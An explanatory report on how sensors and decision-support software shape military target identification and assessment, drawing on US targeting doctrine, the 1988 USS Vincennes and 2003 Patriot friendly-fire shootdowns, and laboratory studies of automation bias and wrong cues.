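# Human-machine interaction in finding and fixing targets, and its effect on target assessment

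## How a target is found, fixed and judged, and where machines come in

Targeting is the work of choosing what to attack in war and matching each target with a suitable response. Most of it happens before anyone fires. Someone has to notice a possible target, establish what and where it is, and decide whether attacking it would be lawful and useful. Armed forces now use machines for much of the noticing and identifying. These include sensors, such as radar, and decision-support systems, which are software that gathers, analyses or ranks information and offers results that a person may accept or reject. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early ones ran on decision trees written by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large bodies of data. The people who judge a target therefore often first see it as a mark on a screen,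 a score or an entry in a list, which can affect what they decide.

### The six stages of an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine of the US armed forces, divides an attack on a target that emerges during operations into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence is commonly called the "kill chain". The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still devotes a lesson to it, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists the same six stages. The US Army also has its own shorter scheme: decide, detect, deliver and assess.

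A truck parked behind a farm building at dusk, with a long load under a tarpaulin, may be carrying a rocket launcher or irrigation pipes.

*Find.* A drone crew is searching the area because planners have listed it as a likely launch site. The camera picks up the truck, and either an analyst or a recognition program flags it for a closer look. Staff then decide whether to pursue the detection at once, pass it to colleagues who plan attacks further ahead, keep watching, or discard it. If it turns out to be something protected, they may enter it on the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals and schools. If they pursue the detection, they pass it on as a nomination, which is a potential target that needs more work.

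In the *fix* stage, the staff point more sensors at the truck and combine the results, often with software. This produces a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the opportunity will last. Positive identification means determining what the object is from its observed characteristics.

To *track* the truck as it drives off, an operator or a tracking program keeps it in view and updates its position. If they lose it among trees, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again, because the truck that comes out on the far side may be a different one.

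*Target.* Operations staff check that an attack would fit the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate the harm to people and property nearby, choose a weapon and seek approval from whoever has the authority to give it. The approved target and chosen means of attack then pass to the next step.

In the *engage* step, the order goes to an aircrew or a missile battery, who must receive and understand it. Before and during the attack, they keep checking that the object is what the order describes, a process called combat identification.

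*Assess.* Analysts study the footage to see whether the weapon hit, make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend a second attack.

The target stage starts from the positive identification made in the fix stage, so its checks may not catch a mistake in that identification. The officer who reviews the target under the law and the rules of engagement assesses a rocket launcher, because that is what the file describes. If the load is really pipes, even a faultless legal review will end in approval. Combat identification gives the crew another chance to notice the error, but only if they can see something the earlier analysts could not.

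Staff may also run the stages at the same time. When one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that find and fix may happen almost together, followed by "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

### Checks before the attack

In the last stage, "assess", people examine the results of an attack, so "post-strike assessment" is a clearer name for it. Target assessment is the judgement of what a target is and whether forces may attack it, made before anyone releases a weapon. It has no stage of its own. Its factual part falls mostly in the "fix" stage, and its legal part at the start of the "target" stage.

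Target assessment includes vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, and validation, which checks whether attacking the target fits the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims. Unlike validation, vetting is optional. A commander asks intelligence agencies for it when there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified a target, or when a site may serve both civilian and military purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies and take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. According to the student guide of the Joint Targeting School, staff who cannot get an answer from an agency record this and must tell the commander or the officer who validates targets.

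Validation, by contrast, is the commander's responsibility, though the commander may delegate it to a general or admiral. A legal adviser makes a recommendation. A truck described as a rocket launcher can therefore pass validation even if no outside agency has checked that description.

The amount of checking depends largely on the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance, such as a headquarters building. Analysts open an electronic folder on the building and add the building to a list of candidate targets. After validation and any vetting, they move it to a list of approved targets, from which commanders nominate it for attack in a particular period. Staff check it against the no-strike list at each level. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as the truck. The Joint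 Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both cases but concede that analysts may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack.

Planning ahead has its own weakness. A planned target also goes through the six stages on the day, but by then the steps serve to confirm earlier decisions. An error that entered the folder months before will survive unless someone tasked with confirming those decisions reopens them. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a warning in the Pentagon's target development manual that carelessness at this point can, in extreme cases, cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

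### The four functions that machines can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard account of degrees of automation. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can set each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model is general, but it fits the truck well.

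| Function | Main stages | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Find, fix, track | An analyst steers the camera and watches the video | Software steers the camera and marks every vehicle |
| Analysing information | Find, fix, track | An analyst compares the truck with photographs of launchers | Software combines video, radio signals and maps into the label "launcher" and a score |
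| Choosing an action | Target | Staff draft the options and a commander picks one | Software ranks the targets and pairs each with a weapon |
| Carrying out the action | Engage | A crew aims and fires | A weapon fires without further human input |

Post-strike assessment brings the first two functions back, since someone or something must look at the damage and interpret it.

Because the levels are separate, the statement that "a human makes the decision" describes only one row of the table. A commander can leave the choice of action entirely to people while software acquires and analyses nearly everything the commander knows about the target. Programs such as Project Maven, the US military's best-known effort to automate the analysis of drone video, began in the upper rows. Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example,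 an analyst who used to search video for trucks instead checks trucks that a program has marked, which requires a different kind of attention.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that its Avengers recognition software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. It also says AI can cut the time analysts spend searching imagery by up to 90%. The ministry does not say how often the software marks the wrong thing. If the 70% figure is accurate, the other 30% of the equipment goes unidentified in real time unless a person or another sensor picks it up.

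### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when a driver follows satellite navigation the wrong way into a one-way street despite a visible no-entry sign. An error of omission is failing to notice something, or to act, because the machine gave no alert, as when a writer misses "form" typed for "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it.

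The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a commuter might abandon a route planner after one bad journey and go back to a usual route that is slower on most days.

An analyst who accepts the label "launcher" for the truck, even though the ends of the pipes are visible, commits an error of commission. Overlooking a real launcher nearby because the program did not mark it is an error of omission. Aversion would lead the analyst to dismiss a correct warning that the truck is civilian.

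A high rate of agreement between people and a machine does not prove automation bias. If a program is right 95 times in 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 95 times, and a reviewer who approves everything unread will agree all 100 times. The two reviewers differ only in the five cases where the program is wrong, and someone has to know the true answers to identify those cases.

### How find and fix shape the later judgement

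Work done in find and fix can alter a later judgement in five ways, not only by biasing the reviewer. It can affect which objects anyone examines, how those objects are labelled, and how many cases the reviewer must judge and how quickly. The objects' provenance can also be lost, and the machine and the reviewer can make the same errors.

A reviewer who can reject false alarms still won't consider an object that never appears on the screen. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. Palantir says it can notify operators automatically when data meet rules that users have set. Those rules then determine much of what people look at. Missed objects can matter even when the proposed target is genuine. If the program marks a launcher but not a family car beside it, the estimate of harm to civilians will be based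 on incomplete information.

An analyst shown an unmarked picture of a truck asks what it is, but an analyst shown the same picture with a red box and the words "rocket launcher" is more likely to ask whether there is any reason to disagree. Wood and colleagues argue that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when people formally make the whole decision. They consider this more dangerous in systems that nominate targets than in systems that only process intelligence, because a nomination is closer to a killing, although both can make the same mistakes. The boundary between the two is not firm, since a processed report that calls a truck a launcher goes much of the way towards nominating it.

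Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and how certain it was. The conventional process has some rules for recording it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes rules for citing sources in a target folder, where staff set out the evidence that a building is, say, a weapons store and not an ordinary shop. For moving targets, the Joint Targeting School requires location updates to include the latest time and the sensor. Automated analysis can remove these details. Wood and colleagues mention an audio system from the company Primer that, by the company's account, filters intercepted speech, translates it and reduces it to a few bullet points. They worry that a poorly trained system could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. An officer who reads only the summary cannot hear the original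 phrase. Similarly, a score of 0.9 for the truck looks the same whether it comes from clear video from a minute ago or a faint radio signal from yesterday.

If software proposes more targets and nobody adds staff, reviewers have less time for each one. An officer with eight hours can give 20 proposed targets 24 minutes each, but 240 targets only two minutes each. Reviewers already faced time pressure before recent AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), which sets standards for developing targets, includes a time frame for "expedited" vetting. But automation can speed up the search far more easily than it can speed up a lawyer's reading or an agency's reply. Faster work in find and fix could instead leave more time for judgement, if commanders chose to use the saved time that way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine seeks a shorter interval between detection and attack, since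 a target that has time to move may escape.

Even a reviewer with ample time and no undue trust in machines can repeat a machine's error, because both may depend on the same data. The chance that a wrong label survives review is

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the machine is wrong).

Suppose a program labels 10 out of 100 harmless trucks as launchers. A reviewer with separate evidence, who misses one such mistake in ten, wrongly confirms one truck. A reviewer who studies the same blurred image as the program, in which pipes look like launch tubes, may wrongly confirm eight or nine. Hiding the program's answer from this reviewer would not help much, because the image itself is misleading. The problem is older than automation, since two people who consult the same outdated map have the same difficulty. But a shared database can spread one mistake to every target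 that depends on it.

People disagree about whether a human decision at the end can make up for all this. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine relies on that decision. In its approach, technology helps to detect a target and speeds up its assessment, a person takes the final decision to engage, and developers must limit a system's autonomy according to how serious an error could be. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this view of the technology is too benign. Systems involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, they argue, can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal weight, so that much is settled before the final decision-maker is involved. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, sees the potential for AI to eliminate the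 errors people introduce in vetting, though he would keep commanders as the final arbiters and rejects methods whose results cannot be explained. He gives no error rates for vetting with and without AI, but much of the disagreement depends on such figures, including how often people catch a machine's mistakes after seeing its answer and whether the two together make fewer mistakes than people working alone.

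## Two air defence disasters: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews see nearly all their targets through a machine's display and may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The equipment on Vincennes had accurate data about the airliner's flight, but the crew misread or overlooked much of it. The Patriot software classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews accepted the classification.

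### Flight 655, minute by minute

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded the airliner's flight and many of the operators' button presses, so a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with the data. Their report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs a little over seven minutes. Its times are in Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind local time.

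The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, at 900 feet, and it became track 4474. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran. The identification supervisor looked at a list of airline departures, which showed the flight's scheduled departure as 06:20.

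At 06:48 the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes, reported the same aircraft as track 4131 over the data link between the ships. The computers on Vincennes correctly matched the two tracks, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.

From 06:49, the crew radioed five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one, but nobody on the airliner answered. Briefers had told the crews of arriving ships that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The warnings described the aircraft by details such as course, speed and height, and the investigators found that such calls did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.

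The label "F-14" appeared at 06:50. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Flight 655 replied throughout with code 6760 in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. But the identification supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II, and Airbus had never fitted Mode II equipment to its airliners. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14.

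He had read the code on a separate device, which picked up replies from a range set by its user. He had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the aircraft he had selected on his screen. Atmospheric conditions were also carrying signals unusually far that morning. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it plausible that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, though nobody could verify this. Several other operators remembered a Mode II reply. The main system never linked one to Flight 655, and an operator who queried the aircraft again got only a Mode III reply. Someone nevertheless tagged the track "F-14" on the large shared display.

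At 06:51 the ship's senior air defence officer told the task force commander, who was on another ship, that an Iranian F-14 was 28 nautical miles away and that Vincennes intended to fire at 20 unless it turned. The commander agreed, provided the crew warned the aircraft first. He had no time to verify that it was an F-14, so he relied on the ship's identification. In the same minute an officer on Vincennes jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

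The aircraft was 20 nautical miles from the ship at 06:52, but Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Aegis showed it climbing through about 10,000 feet, but by some accounts operators were already saying that it was descending. At about 15 nautical miles, the tactical information coordinator, who reported on air tracks to the ship's senior officers, began calling out its range in every gap on the internal voice circuit. Soon he was also giving a falling altitude, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

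Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit Flight 655 at 13,500 feet, while the aircraft was still climbing inside its air corridor.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Two recent works treat the disaster as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft ascending from launch". In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite that report for the claim that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner". They give the crew's rejection of this output as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

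The 1988 investigation confirms the ascent but not the identification. Aegis had the aircraft's correct position, speed, altitude and transponder code, but these did not establish its identity. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Iranian military aircraft had also replied in Mode III and had at times followed civil air routes, so even an operator who read the display perfectly would have had some doubt.

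People entered the identities in the system. One operator entered "unknown assumed enemy" and another entered "F-14". The US Department of Defense records an automatic identification rule that was available to the system, but it covered aircraft flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the speed of Flight 655, and would have labelled them "assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". Similarly, in the table of Aegis functions that Kahn and colleagues drew up in 2024, either a user assigns an identity to a track or a rule assigns a broad one such as friend, unknown or hostile.

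Two men on USS Sides correctly concluded from the data that the track was a regular Iranian airline flight, one of them after reading its altitude and a Mode III code. They said they told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides, whose ship was not in the aircraft's path, also judged it no threat, but his reasons would also have applied to a fighter: how far it would pass from his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar signals, and precedent.

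Algorithm aversion requires advice that someone can reject, and no display on Vincennes identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Some evidence suggests that the crew relied on people more than on data. The senior air defence officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. However, the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 probably began with a machine reading that the supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft, which is closer to an error of commission. The crew gave that reading too much weight and neglected several others.

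### Why the crew believed the aircraft was descending

Fogarty's team set the altitudes that operators remembered beside those that Aegis had recorded.

| Distance from Vincennes | Recorded by Aegis | Remembered by an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| About 12 nautical miles or less | 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |

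From top to bottom, the recorded altitudes rise and the remembered ones fall. The remembered figures come from four people, so one person's mistake cannot explain them all. A fifth operator also recalled 7,800 feet, at the time of the last warning. After the airliner climbed past that height, Aegis did not show it there again until after the missiles had struck, so he may have been remembering a later reading. That would not explain the reports of descent that officers heard before Rogers fired.

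The display made this mistake easy to make and hard to notice. The large screens the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. A small readout at each console listed it among the aircraft's course, speed and other details, and an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that the Navy look at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and to separate crucial information from the rest.

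The change of track number may also explain the reports of descent. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted the discarded number, 4474, as the track number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. During the next minute an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen data for that aircraft. Anyone who checked on the threat using its old number could have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Nobody has proved that this happened. The recordings did not capture what Rogers and his senior air defence officer called up on their own consoles, and Crowe wrote that the investigation could not satisfactorily explain the reports of descent.

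A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the Navy sent to Bahrain favoured stress as the explanation. They described "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives information that does not fit. The tactical information coordinator was certain that he was watching an F-14 coming to attack, though Crist noted that the coordinator's own readout would have shown a steady climb. The ship was making hard turns at 30 knots because one of its guns had jammed, and books and loose equipment were falling from the desks.

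Crist also blamed the way the crew had organised the work. Rogers had moved his most trusted air defence officer to a seat beside him. This left an inexperienced officer to coordinate the air defence team and, in Crist's view, removed a double check on its reports. In the last two minutes the inexperienced officer repeatedly pressed "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. The trusted officer, who was also talking to the task force by radio, passed the report of a descent to Rogers as fact, though a glance at the readout in front of him would have shown that it was wrong.

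Crist thought that this last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also argued that the label "F-14" made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted in the same way. If he was right, the most important label was "assumed hostile", which an operator applied in the first minute under a rule based only on where the aircraft came from. Crist ordered his staff to correct that rule.

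Rogers's decision to wait at 20 nautical miles counts against part of Crowe's argument, because he already had both the F-14 label and permission to fire. By the time he fired, the aircraft was much closer and his officers were telling him that it was diving. The evidence cannot show how much each of these changes influenced his decision. According to Crist, Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

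Crowe repeated the false reports in his first public account of the engagement, saying that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points.

The official conclusion was that the disaster was an accident and involved no culpable conduct on the ship. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. Nobody faced disciplinary action, and a memorandum reproduced in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of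 Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) instructed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of one officer. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had already reported from leaks that the findings would blame overwrought sailors and not Aegis.

Others thought that stress had received too much attention. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* includes a thesis from June 1992 that explains the disaster by organisational and contextual factors instead. The official findings give considerable support to that view. Stress may explain why a frightened man misread a number, but not why the aircraft was initially classed as an assumed enemy, why the large screens did not show its altitude, or why one person's report could reach the captain unchecked.

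### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot of the second had just begun his descent. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed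 both crew members at once.

The software already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's IFF query was not an independent check, and a single fault affected both the classification and the crew's check of it. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented both the classification and the shooting.

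The battery had few other ways to check. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they could have helped only if the Tornado's Mode 1 equipment still worked. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

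The crew's best check was to wait, as the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had delayed firing. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms or on the weapons that Iraq had. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

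Much less is public about the F/A-18, whose pilot is named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published only a summary of its report and kept the rest classified. According to the summary, Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must have been the F/A-18. The summary omits what the crew that fired on White saw, how long they had and what they could check. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile.

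Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar.

### Why the Patriot crews accepted the classification

The Defense Science Board named three shortcomings. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems did not share and combine their data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

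It was poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The batteries also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is a tiny fraction of the sorties but 2 of the 11 objects engaged. A crew looking at a missile symbol needed to know the second proportion, and training that taught them to trust the software did not prepare them to ask for it.

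The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, the battery's isolation and the routes assigned to returning aircraft. It did not list stress. The board thought the criteria were far too broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known Iraqi threat. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and noted that the battery had followed its self-defence rules (Caplin, 2004).

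Critics put more emphasis on the crews' trust in the machine. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who found "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators, and another who argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in practice fully automatic. They note that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. According to SpaceNews's summary, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators had too small a role in choosing targets.

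Uncritical trust only partly explains the Tornado case. The crew queried the aircraft, and its transponder's silence agreed with the software's classification. A more sceptical crew with the same screen, the same silent transponder and the same minute to decide would have had little reason to doubt the symbol, unless someone had taught them how often it could be wrong. The broad criteria and the missing connections explain more of this error than the operators' state of mind does, while training best explains why they did not wait. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training, but more control would not have given this crew more information.

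### Army and Navy practice

The crew of the Vincennes could have discovered that the aircraft was not descending if they had used their equipment better, since their consoles showed its true altitude. The Patriot crew could not have learned from their display that the object was a Tornado, even if they had studied it for the whole minute, so they needed evidence from outside the battery or a rule that made them wait for it.

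In their 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems have similar modes, from manual identification to firing without human input. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained its crews by what critics called "rote drills". Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy gives more weight to human decisions, and has several qualified sailors help identify a track even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They conclude that an organisation can build in a bias towards the machine or towards people, and that neither bias prevents accidents.

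The conclusion is reasonable, but the two cases are weak evidence that the services' differing attitudes caused the differing errors. The shootings happened 15 years apart, against different threats and with different information available, whereas a laboratory study of wrong cues can hold such factors constant. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues cite also dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes fired, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply to assume that the contact is an enemy, and the Patriot software classified the Tornado on much the same assumption.

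## Simulated targeting: what happens when the machine's cue is wrong

A cue is a mark, label or alert by which a machine directs a person's attention to an object. In a laboratory, experimenters can give the same people the same task with a correct cue, a wrong cue or no cue, and can check each response against a known answer. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 1980, using battlefield maps, radar images and rooms full of toy blocks. Correct cues usually helped people. The harm from wrong cues depended on what the cue told people and how easily they could check it.

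### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 people a simplified "sensor to shooter" task, named for the path from the sensor that detects a target to the unit that fires on it. Participants looked at a display of enemy and friendly units, picked the most dangerous enemy and matched it with a friendly unit that could attack it, under time pressure.

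The experiment used four types of support. An information aid presented facts relevant to the choice but left the decision to the participant. Three decision aids proposed pairings of target and attacker, and differed in how far they narrowed the options. In the four-function model of automation, the information aid analyses information, while the decision aids partly automate the choice of action. The experimenters also varied reliability, making the support correct in either 80% or 60% of cases.

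People decided faster with correct support than they did unaided, but incorrect support made them less accurate. At the higher level of reliability, errors by each of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than errors by the information aid did. At the lower level, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

A likely reason for the difference at 80% is that someone with an information aid still has to compare the options and may notice that a figure looks odd, while someone with a recommended pairing can accept it without comparing anything. Rovira and colleagues advised designers to offer an information aid, or some other way to inspect the raw data, if they cannot guarantee a fully reliable decision aid. Their result at 60% limits this advice, because an information aid offers little protection if its information is often wrong.

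Adding more information does not always help. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reviews a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty in which people looked for targets among blurred silhouettes. An aid put a black square around suspected targets, and participants could ask why it had marked an object. One version showed the closest match from its library, another added a confidence rating to that match, and a third showed the three closest matches in order. Every version detected 90% of targets and had a false alarm rate of either 10% or 40%.

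People detected targets better with any of these aids than without one. Seeing three ranked matches led to the best results when the aid was accurate, but the worst of the aided conditions when it was inaccurate. Most participants said they would prefer a single match with a confidence rating when short of time. In a follow-up experiment with that version, decisions took about 25% longer than unaided ones, possibly because people were calling up the supporting information.

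In other experiments that See and colleagues review, participants had to assign infrared images of ships to one of seven classes. The aid suggested a class, and people could accept or reject it. Weisgerber and Savage found in 1990 that people identified more ships with the aid than without it, even when it was right only half the time, which is still well above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. When Kibbe and Weisgerber repeated the task with time limits of two to eight seconds, only the aids that were right 70% or 90% of the time gave a statistically significant improvement. The time limit made no difference to accuracy, and even the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds.

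These results average cases where the aid was right with cases where it was wrong. An aid can raise average performance and still make people worse on the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones where a human check matters.

### How a mark shortens a search

A person looking for one vehicle among many similar ones usually has to inspect them one at a time. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the standard formula for the average time this takes:

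ST = a + nT/2

ST is the search time and n is the number of other objects in the scene. T is the time to inspect one object and rule it out, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because, on average, the searcher finds the target about halfway through. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the search time falls to a + T.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, people searched a room containing 32 objects. The team estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at about a third of a second.

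- Without a cue: 4.6 + (32 × 0.33)/2 = 9.9 seconds
- With a perfect cue: 4.6 + 0.33 = 4.9 seconds

The measured times were about 10 and 5 seconds. These times do not test the formula independently, because the team derived the two values from the same experiment.

The cue saves time only by reducing the number of objects the searcher inspects. In this room, it cuts that number from about 16 to one. The saving grows with the size of the scene. With the same values and 200 objects, an unaided search would take about 38 seconds, and a cued one would still take about five. The term a accounts for nearly all of those five seconds, and it includes the time taken to confirm that the marked object is the target. To go any faster, the searcher would have to check less carefully.

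The formula assumes that the target is present. If it is absent, an unaided searcher has to rule out every object, and the term nT/2 becomes nT. Someone who suspects that a cue is wrong faces this longer search, which takes far more time than accepting the cue.

### Wrong arrows in a headset

Some cues appear in an augmented-reality headset, which draws computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) write in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* that soldiers already rely on image processing to help identify targets, and increasingly receive it through augmented reality.

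Warden and colleagues tested three such cues on 56 psychology students. Each student spent five seconds studying a picture of an object made of coloured toy blocks, then looked for it among 48 similar objects spread in a half-circle around a room. An arrow in the headset pointed at the suspected object wherever the wearer turned. A small overhead map marked that object's position. An icon kept the studied picture in view but gave no location. Every student also searched without a cue.

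The cue was always right for half of the students. The experimenters warned the other half that it might be wrong, and it was wrong in 17% of their trials. In those trials, the object they had studied was not in the room, and the arrow or map marked a look-alike that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to report that the object was absent.

Without a cue, students were right about 65% of the time. With the arrow, they were about 10 seconds faster, and their accuracy rose to 89% when it was right but fell to 13% when it was wrong. They were slower with the icon than with no cue. Their accuracy with the icon was 80% on normal trials and 43% when the object was absent.

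Students sometimes caught the error. Those who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11. This fits the long search that the formula predicts for anyone who doubts a cue.

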